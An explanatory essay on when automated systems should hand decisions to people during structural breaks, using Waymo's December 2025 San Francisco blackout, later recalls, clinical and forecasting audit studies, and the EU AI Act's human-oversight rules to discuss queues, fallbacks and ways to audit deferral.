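Quotas cause more trouble during a structural break. If a supermarket chain's collapse disrupts 400 products at once, a quota of 50 leaves 350 of them with a model that no longer works. A fixed penalty per handover would let handovers rise to 400, which the planners may not have time for. Neither control solves this, so the system needs an automatic fallback, such as an intercept correction, for the products the planners can't review. Their 50 reviews should go to the products where a mistake would cost the most and where someone knows how the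 collapse will affect sales.

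## What happens when deployed systems hand decisions to people

A structural break can produce more handovers than people have time for. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area. A car has to make decisions within seconds, so it faces new conditions for as long as the lights are out, even though a sales forecaster would treat a one-day blackout as an outlier.

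### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from the company's early days that had worked in smaller outages.

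According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

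Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the rest. Some stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is more than four for every long stop, whatever its cause.

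SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that at least three stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The authority also says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

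The city couldn't easily report these problems, because Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports from a city hearing in March that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At the hearing, a Waymo manager admitted that the company had not performed well.

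### How a break creates a queue

In normal times, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour on average, at random times, and each answer takes a minute. Then 50 workers are busy on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. With 70 on duty, less than 1% of requests would have to wait for a free worker.

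A blackout can make many cars request help at the same time for the same reason. Suppose that 800 moving cars each meet a dark traffic signal every five minutes, or 160 encounters a minute in total, and that 70 workers each clear one request a minute. If 30% of encounters prompt a request, 48 arrive each minute and the workers keep up. If 50% do, 80 arrive each minute, ten more than the workers can clear. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than four minutes. The workers fall behind once the share passes 70/160, or about 44%, so a modest rise in the cars' uncertainty can start a queue that keeps growing.

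This calculation assumes that 800 cars are always moving. If the fleet has only 800 cars in total, the queue stops growing eventually, because a waiting car doesn't reach any new signals. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $T$ the minutes between dark signals for a moving car, $p$ the share of encounters that prompt a request, and $c$ the number of requests the workers can clear per minute. When requests arrive faster than that, the number of stuck cars levels off at

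$$W = N - \frac{cT}{p}$$

With the numbers above, $W$ = 800 − 70 × 5/0.5 = 100 cars, each stuck for less than a minute and a half. That would be a nuisance but not a crisis. But the result depends heavily on how long each answer takes, and a crowded, unlit junction probably takes longer to assess than an ordinary one.

| Share of encounters that prompt a request | Time to answer one | Cars stuck | Time each is stuck |
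|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 minute | 45 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 1 minute | 100 | 1.4 minutes |
| 30% | 2 minutes | 217 | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 450 | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 31 | 2 minutes |

When half of the encounters prompt a request, doubling the time a remote worker takes to answer makes cars wait about nine times as long. Answer times might well double, since stuck cars make a junction more crowded and harder to judge. Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. A remote worker may therefore answer a request from a car that can't move until someone answers the car in front.

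These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Waymo can replace them with real ones. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and Waymo's remote workers also serve other cities. At the March hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

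The queue also exposes a weakness in the usual way of training systems to defer, which applies a fixed penalty to each handover. During a break, the right penalty for one more handover depends on how many others are already waiting. A car whose software is slightly unsure may do better to go ahead if asking for help would leave it in the junction for 13 minutes, even if asking was the right choice an hour earlier.

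The order of the queue also matters. If a car blocking an ambulance is last among 450, workers reach it in about 13 minutes when they take requests in order of arrival, but in about two if it is moved to the front. Smith thinks sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of workers alone. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company has since told the city that it has created a way to prioritise problems.

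### Waymo's repairs

Waymo made two changes that target the queue directly. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

The alert works as a break detector. One question about a dark signal is weak evidence about the rest of the city, but 50 from the same district in a few minutes almost certainly mean a blackout. The alert uses data the company already had and doesn't need an explanation of what has gone wrong. But it reacts only after the cars have started sending questions, and on 20 December, news of the outage was available about five hours before the surge.

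The regional flag replaces hundreds of small decisions with a single large one. In the invented example, it might cut the share of encounters that prompt a request from 50% to 10%, which would leave about 31 cars stuck at any moment instead of 450, even if each answer still took two minutes. Hiring more people couldn't achieve the same result, because even if a worker were always free, half of the encounters would still involve a two-minute wait, and about 133 cars would be stuck.

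William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the human check. Waymo reports that the 7,000 crossings happened without incident, which is some evidence for this. But remote workers may have approved some of those crossings, and the others were presumably the easiest for the software, so we can't infer from the total how safely the cars would have crossed the junctions where they requested a check if they had proceeded without one.

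The flag also covers only blackouts, and the next break may be something else. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that an earthquake would have left thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. A fallback gives little protection if the event that disables the main system can disable the fallback too. An earthquake could take down the mobile network, and Smith points out that without wireless communication, the cars could get no remote help. Even the 20 December outage affected Waymo's own buildings, so the company began bringing some cars back at about 3 pm.

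### Is the person ready?

More staff would shorten the queue, but wouldn't guarantee good answers. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator also loses the routine practice that builds skill. Bainbridge added that after about half an hour, even a motivated person can't keep watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

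Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some direct evidence of skill loss in medicine. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the loss is real, it is worrying for deferral, because these doctors would be the fallback whenever the AI failed.

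Waymo's remote workers avoid one of Bainbridge's problems. They answer questions instead of watching a car that rarely needs them, so they have less opportunity to lose focus. But they join each situation partway through and have to work out what is happening from a screen. They also get little practice with rare events unless the company stages them.

Someone sitting in the car has a similar difficulty with much less time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 50 and 700 metres respectively. A system that gives every driver the average time will leave the slowest ones unprepared, and even drivers who have taken the wheel may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

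The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how much that understanding matters. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the speed sensors that both the autopilot and the pilots relied on, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the water, far longer than any driver gets. But a co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

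People may also accept a machine's suggestion too easily. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. A person who sees the system's guess before answering is therefore not an independent check on it. One remedy is to get the person's answer first, though they then lose the help of a correct suggestion.

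The clearest documented case of a wrong answer from a remote worker comes from Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside met a school bus on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

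Here the handover turned a correct decision into an illegal one. Waiting until the stop arms folded would have delayed the car by about a minute. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, so they did no better than the worker in Michigan. The investigators have not yet determined why the worker gave the wrong answer.

Driverless-vehicle companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but according to his report, the Austin incident casts doubt on that. A car asks for advice because its software can't settle the question, so it often has little basis for rejecting the answer. Asking a second worker before any action that could kill someone would help. If each worker wrongly says "No" 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 0.04% of the time. But two workers looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake,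 and asking twice doubles the work, which is a serious problem when the queue is already overloaded.

Markey's office also worries about the distance between cars and workers. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas, where the signal takes about 250 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 150 in the United States. The extra tenth of a second could matter if a car were moving while it waited for advice, but not if it had already been stopped in a queue for several minutes. A more relevant concern in the same report is that overseas workers need only a local driving licence and may know American road rules less well. That wouldn't obviously explain the Austin error, since the worker was in Michigan.

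### Cars that went ahead when they should have yielded

Cars stopped and asked too often during the blackout, but in the autumn of 2026 Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way. The company filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says they appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Such recalls change the software or restrict where the cars can go, so the vehicles do not need to go to a garage.

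One Waymo recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The company's cars entered or drove in closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. None of these incidents caused a collision or injury. In another incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake a rolling roadblock before the police blocked it. Police create a rolling roadblock by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic back from an accident or debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

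California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and the company then stopped using freeways in every market. In July, it had already issued a recall over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, gives two causes. The software sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, and it sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone. Adding remote workers doesn't help with the second cause, because the software won't request help with a closure it hasn't recognised.

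The other November recall concerns junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the recall followed a collision involving a Waymo car that was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. The company finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

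NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers a December 2025 recall for a similar mistake, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. In such cases a car should stay stopped until it has positive evidence that it can go, such as a wave from the officer, and losing sight of the officer isn't such evidence.

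But a car that waits for positive evidence may wait a long time, as the blackout showed. Making cars quicker to go would have reduced the jams in San Francisco, but could also make them more likely to pass a school bus or an officer. Reducing both errors at once requires recognising the situation better, which has proved hard even for a known problem. According to Reuters, the regulator is investigating the school-bus update because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said the update was installed.

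These failures are rare given how far Waymo's cars drive, which was more than four million miles a week in February 2026. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, which is a strong reason to let them drive in ordinary conditions. But that figure is weak evidence of how they handle blackouts and roadblocks, which are so small a part of their driving that the cars could handle them badly without changing the average much.

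### Choosing a fallback

The blackout and the recalls involve several different fallbacks, each of which can fail in its own way.

| Fallback | Suits | Main danger during a break |
|---|---|---|
| A remote worker answers each request | Occasional, unrelated problems | Long queues and wrong answers |
| The car stops where it is | Short delays on quiet roads | Cars block traffic and emergency vehicles |
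| The car leaves the traffic and parks | Loss of contact or a long delay | There may be nowhere to park |
| One rule for the whole fleet | Many cars with the same problem | Every car repeats a bad rule |

A car that stops in the middle of a junction only moves the risk to other road users, although people often call any stop safe. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't does not automatically qualify. He says a car that does this while waiting for help is arguably less automated than its maker claims. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with a remote worker. A very long wait for an answer should probably trigger the same response, since the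 car gets no help either way.

Parking a fleet is hard in a crisis. At 8:24 pm on the day of the blackout, Waymo's chief executive told the mayor that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back, and that pulling over might sometimes be better because of the congestion. If the company had told the cars to do this at 4 pm, they would have had more room, but passengers would have lost nearly two more hours of a service that was still mostly working. Whether that would have been a good trade depends on how likely the surge looked at 4 pm, when the company was telling reporters that it was still serving the city.

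Waymo's freeway suspension is also a fleet-wide rule, and is much easier to defend. Trips take longer, but the rule doesn't depend on remote workers or on detecting closed lanes, and a car on a city street can't drive into a freeway construction zone. A rule that sends every car ahead is riskier than one that keeps every car away, because a mistake in the first kind puts people in danger at hundreds of junctions at once.

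People are therefore more useful during a break if they make the few decisions that apply to many cases, such as when to declare a blackout or suspend service, and leave the repetitive ones to the software. They also need to be available for cases that don't fit the rule, such as the car in front of the fire engine. The soft-drinks distributor could divide the work the same way. If a supermarket chain collapses and disrupts 400 products, one manager can decide once to stop all deliveries to that chain, and the planners can spend their time on the products that other shops may now want more of.

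## How to audit whether deferral works

To tell whether asking for help made Waymo's cars safer during the San Francisco blackout, an auditor would need to know what each car would have done without help. An organisation that saves only its final decisions can't make this comparison, and usually can't work out later what its system would have done alone.

### What to record

For every case, whether or not the system deferred, an audit needs:

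- the model's output, saved before anyone changes it
- the person's own answer, if possible from before they saw the model's
- the person's reason
- what the person and the model knew at the time
- the outcome

The model's output is the easiest of these to lose, because there is no obvious reason to save a forecast that nobody will use. Without it, though, nobody can tell whether deferring helped. Suppose the distributor's system defers during the strike, the planner forecasts 600 cases and the shops buy 500. Deferring cut the error from 500 cases to 100 if the model would have forecast 1,000, but raised it from 20 to 100 if the model would have forecast 520.

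The planner should write down the reason for overriding the model before the sales figures arrive, because people can easily misremember having expected a strike once it has happened. If the planner writes "strike from Monday, 600 cases in stock" on Thursday, an auditor can check that the planner knew of a broken-leg cue and wasn't just reacting to a poor week. The auditor also needs the sales figures as they stood on Thursday, because someone may have corrected them later.

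*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, errors and the like are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercises. It therefore makes sense to record who received each handover, how long it waited and how long the person spent on it, since a reviewer who approves 200 cases at four seconds each is probably not reviewing them. Some companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants them to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention.

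### Counting good and bad deferrals

The table sorts 1,000 invented decisions by whether the system deferred and by whose answer turned out better.

| | Person better | Machine better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not deferred | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Deferring helped in 60% of the 100 cases the system handed over. The system chose those cases fairly well, since a person would have done better in only 24% of all 1,000 cases. But it handed over only 60 of the 240 cases that a person would have handled better, or 25%. It also handed over 40 of the 760 that the machine would have handled better, or about 5%. An auditor needs all these figures, because a system could hand over all 240 by deferring every case.

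Counting good and bad deferrals also doesn't measure how large the errors were. If each of the 60 good deferrals removed 20 cases of forecast error and each of the 40 bad ones added 50, deferring increased the total error by 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 cases, and it also took people's time.

The row for cases that the system kept is hard to fill in because nobody normally asks a person about them, but the company can check a random sample. Suppose it picks 45 of the 900, asks planners for a forecast without showing them the model's, and finds that the planners were better in 9. Scaling up gives the 180 in the table. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 10% and 35%, which is 90 to 315 cases. The system may therefore have deferred on anywhere from 16% to 40% of the cases that a person would have handled better.

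This method doesn't work when the decision changes the outcome. If a remote worker tells a car to wait, nobody learns whether it would have crossed safely. The company then needs to run a field trial, as the retailers that measured profit did. It can assign borderline cases at random to the person or the machine. It may have to use a simulator if a mistake could kill someone.

### Forecast value added

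Sales forecasters already have a procedure for this kind of audit, called forecast value added, which Michael Gilliland popularized in a 2010 book. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) describes the steps. A company lists everyone who can change a forecast and saves the number after each change. It also makes a crude benchmark forecast, such as last week's sales. Once it knows actual sales, it compares the error before and after each step, then improves or removes the steps that made the forecast worse.

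Here is an invented year with 48 ordinary weeks and four weeks after a break. The figures are average percentage errors.

| Forecast | Ordinary weeks | Weeks after the break | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's sales | 14% | 30% | 15.2% |
| Model | 10% | 42% | 12.5% |
| After the planner's changes | 11% | 28% | 12.3% |
| After a sales meeting | 12% | 33% | 13.6% |

The planner made ordinary forecasts slightly worse but cut the error after the break by 14 points, a benefit that barely shows in the full-year average. But switching to last week's sales would have achieved 12 of those 14 points without a planner. The meeting made the forecasts worse in both periods, so the company should drop it.

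Doherty works for Lokad, a company that sells supply-chain optimisation, and he recommends the kind of probabilistic, finance-based approach it specialises in. He mainly objects that forecast value added can't show whether an adjustment worked for the reason the planner expected. If marketing raises a forecast because of a new slogan and sales then rise, something else may have caused the increase. He concludes that changes to a forecast are only ever lucky or unlucky.

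That goes too far, because repeated results can make luck an unlikely explanation even when nobody knows the cause. Doherty himself cites a hypothetical example from Gilliland in which a consensus forecast did worse in 11 of 13 weeks. If the consensus were as likely to help as to harm, and the weeks were independent, a record that bad would occur about 1% of the time. Gilliland also warns against drawing conclusions from a single period. The reason for past success still matters for predicting performance in a break. A planner who succeeds by hearing about promotions early may have no special knowledge of a pandemic, so an audit should score adjustments separately by their stated reason.

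Several of Doherty's other criticisms are stronger. A department that managers judge by its value added may start changing forecasts just to look useful. Greater accuracy may also be worth less than it costs, which Gilliland accepts, giving the example of an analyst who improves accuracy by one percentage point. The benchmark's accuracy can also be misleading. If shops ration a product during a pandemic, sales become artificially steady and repeating last week's figure predicts them very well, but those sales are a poor measure of what customers want.

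He would use the procedure once, to show overconfident forecasters how often they are wrong, rather than continuously. That may be sensible for routine adjustments, but a company that stops keeping records after one audit will have none when the next break comes.

### Does the person know something the model doesn't?

A person can have useful information and still be less accurate than a model, so a company that compares average errors may remove someone whose knowledge it needs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such information in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract.

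Doctors deciding whether to admit each patient or send them home could use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which rates risk from nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

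| | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home 27% of the serious cases, so it is a poor replacement for the doctors. Admitting patients with a score above 1 comes closer to matching them, since it would have admitted nearly as many serious cases as the doctors did, with fewer unnecessary admissions.

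The test asks whether doctors can tell apart patients who look identical to the score:

1. Pair patients who have the same values on all nine characteristics.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' admission decisions, then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and find how often the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

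If the doctors know nothing beyond the nine characteristics, swapping their decisions between two patients with identical values should correct mistakes about as often as it creates them. Suppose a doctor admits one patient and sends home another with the same values, and only the first turns out to need surgery. Swapping the decisions turns two correct ones into two mistakes. A swap makes no difference if both patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

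Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased mistakes in 42 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. None of their 1,000 rounds of random swapping did as well as the doctors' actual decisions. The doctors were evidently using something besides those values, which might include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

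This shows only that the nine characteristics are not enough. A model with access to the patient's medication list might capture what the doctors knew. The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes, because a patient already in hospital is more likely to get urgent treatment. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided on treatment, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

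### From identical cases to similar ones

Exact matches become rare as the number of inputs grows. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore group cases that a chosen set of models can't usefully tell apart. A group $S$ qualifies if, for every model $f$ in the set,

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X),\,Y \mid X\in S\big)\big|\le\alpha$$

where $X$ is the inputs, $Y$ is the outcome and $\alpha$ is a small number. Within such a group, the models' predictions have almost no linear relation to what happens. If a person's predictions still do, the person is adding something that none of these models offers.

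Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays that eight leading AI models and three radiologists checked for a collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists counted as the right answer. Overall, the three radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But on 148 of the X-rays all eight models predicted a collapsed lung, and the reported percentages imply that 42 of those patients didn't have one.

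| | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Correctly diagnosed, of 106 | Correct in total, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 106 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 89 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 77 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 99 | 107 |

The radiologists clearly had useful information, but handing these cases to the first radiologist would hardly have changed the number of correct answers, and handing them to the second would have reduced it. It is better to combine a radiologist's opinion with the model's. When the first radiologist said that a lung was healthy, 17 of the 35 patients had a collapsed lung, compared with 89 of the 113 others. That radiologist's opinion should therefore lower the estimated risk from 72% to 49% if it is "healthy" and raise it to 79% if it isn't. It is also better to combine planners' opinions with the model's when the planners pass this kind of test.

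Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. Their training data contained 669 groups of identical patients, most with only a handful of people, so they couldn't reliably tell which patients benefited most from a doctor's judgment. Grouping patients whom a family of simple decision trees couldn't tell apart left only seven groups. Doctors' decisions still carried information within groups, but using them to improve predictions for 724 other patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could have been chance.

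The seven groups did suggest where to defer. One policy sent a single group to the doctors and decided the other 86% of cases automatically. It admitted 97.4% of serious cases, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and cut admissions among patients who didn't need to stay from 77% to about 54%. Under clinical guidelines, automatic rules should find at least 99% of serious cases, so Alur and colleagues caution against using this policy for real patients. They also displayed the best of 2,187 possible policies as judged on the same 724 patients, so some of those probably looked good by luck and would do worse on new patients.

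All these tests use records from past conditions to measure what people know. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to conditions that change over time. A planner may pass the test for three years because a buyer at a supermarket chain tells them about orders in advance. If the chain collapses, they lose that source. Another planner may fail the test in ordinary years but be the only person to hear that a factory will close. To learn what people know during breaks, the company has to run the test on cases from breaks, and it will have very few.

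### When there are only 20 cases

Suppose the system deferred 20 cases during a break, and the person beat the model in 13 of them. The success rate is 65%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85%, so the person may beat the model in most cases or in slightly fewer than half. If the true rate is 65%, a company needs about 85 independent cases for an 80% chance of ruling out an even split.

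Measuring the size of the errors can help. If deferring reduced the error by an average of 60 cases, with a standard deviation of 100, the 95% interval for the average reduction would be about 13 to 107 cases. The company could then be fairly confident that deferring helped in this break, even though the count of wins left it unsure.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent, which is unlikely in a single break. When a supermarket chain collapses, a planner who overestimates how much its rivals will buy makes the same mistake for every product. If the results for any two products have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ products carry as much information about the average as

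$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 products are worth about 3. All 400 products that the collapse affected would still be worth only 3.3. The company therefore needs records from more breaks.

An auditor can replay past crises, giving people and models only the information available on each date. A sales model is fairly easy to test this way if the company retrains it using only data from before the crisis. Planners and language models that already know how the crisis ended are harder to test fairly. Hiding names and dates may not stop a language model from recognising the pandemic. The auditor can ask it what happened next and drop any case it recalls, but the model may have learned about an event even if it doesn't recall it when asked.

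Simulated breaks are better for testing the handover than for testing human judgment. A company could feed a 30% drop in sales into a copy of its system, then time the alarm and check whether it reaches the right planner. It could also simulate 400 such drops at once to test whether the requests overwhelm its staff, as they did at Waymo. The planners' forecasts in a drill are much weaker evidence of their judgment, because the planners know it is a drill and have no worried customers to telephone. Those calls may be what gives people their advantage in a real break.

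Random checks give an unbiased picture of the cases the system keeps, but a constant checking rate yields little data on breaks. If a break affects 40 products for five weeks, checking 5% of the 200 forecasts gives ten comparisons. Raising the rate to 50% after an alarm would give 100, but the comparisons would still be correlated and would take up planners' time when planners have the least to spare.

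Companies could also pool their records to collect more real judgments from breaks, which any one company rarely sees. Fildes and Goodwin drew on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, but Doherty quotes the researchers as saying that none of those datasets documented the reasons for the adjustments. A useful pool would need the same fields from every company, including the reason and the model's unused forecast. It would also need different kinds of break, since 20 companies' records of the pandemic mostly describe one event. Pooling still seems the most promising way to learn whether human judgment helps in breaks, while drills are the quickest way to find a handover that doesn't work.

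### Manual adjustments at banks

Banks have similar problems with their loan-loss models. When managers think a model is missing a risk, they can adjust its estimate by hand, which is known as an overlay or post-model adjustment. In 2020, for example, unemployment jumped in many countries, but government support helped borrowers keep up their payments. A model fitted to ordinary recessions could therefore predict far too many defaults. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects banks to have procedures for independent review of these adjustments.

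Independent review is useful, but it can't replace a comparison with the outcome. Suppose a model predicts losses of £50 million, managers add £20 million, and the bank loses £55 million. The adjustment raised the error from £5 million to £15 million, but one result doesn't show that it was unreasonable. An adjustment often covers a whole group of loans, so a bank may get only a few results from a crisis. The bank should at least record which risk each adjustment covers and what would justify removing it. Otherwise an adjustment may stay in place after someone adds the same risk to the model, and the bank will count that risk twice.

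### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain products and listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a distributor's sales forecasts would normally be exempt. The Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override them and stop them safely. Providers must also help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

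The duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. According to the regulation, delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement bodies made compliance harder than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

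Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but sets no measure of whether their decisions are better than the system's. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds the duty to raise awareness of the bias hard to enforce. It argues that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. In laboratory experiments, people often ignored advice on when to adjust a forecast, which supports this concern.

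The Act's rules on records are more helpful to an auditor. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is much too short for studying breaks, because a company that deletes its logs after six months will usually have none from the previous break when the next one comes. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, banks can meet the duty to monitor a system by following financial-services rules on internal governance, so the quality of those reviews will matter for AI too.

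### Can oversight rules do harm?

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that people be free to overrule the algorithm, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. In his view, people can't reliably do what any of these rules expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a face-recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which led to more detention.

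He also argues that ineffective oversight gives a flawed system false legitimacy. An agency can praise the algorithm's accuracy when it works and blame the person in charge when it fails. After a faulty face-recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Waymo's school-bus error in Austin carries a similar risk. People could easily blame the remote worker who gave the wrong answer and overlook the company's choice to let a single answer settle the question.

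Some evidence supports human oversight, and Green cites part of it himself. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People also use algorithms better when they have to make their own decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The emergency doctors had information that the risk score lacked, which shows that experts' departures from an algorithm aren't always noise. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it could solve the problem. He also points out that even perfect error-checking wouldn't justify an algorithm that violates people's rights.

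His remedy for an algorithm that needs frequent overrides is to improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for a model that is unreliable every day, but a structural break can ruin a model that worked well for years. Someone still needs the authority to stop the model, even if people are poor at correcting its individual decisions.

Green would keep people involved, but he wants agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. For a system that relies on people during breaks, that evidence should include a drill in which the system hands many cases to people at once, and a comparison of human and model answers from past breaks. If an agency has neither, it hasn't tested its promise that a person will take over in a crisis, and it shouldn't count that promise as a safeguard when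 deciding whether to use the system.
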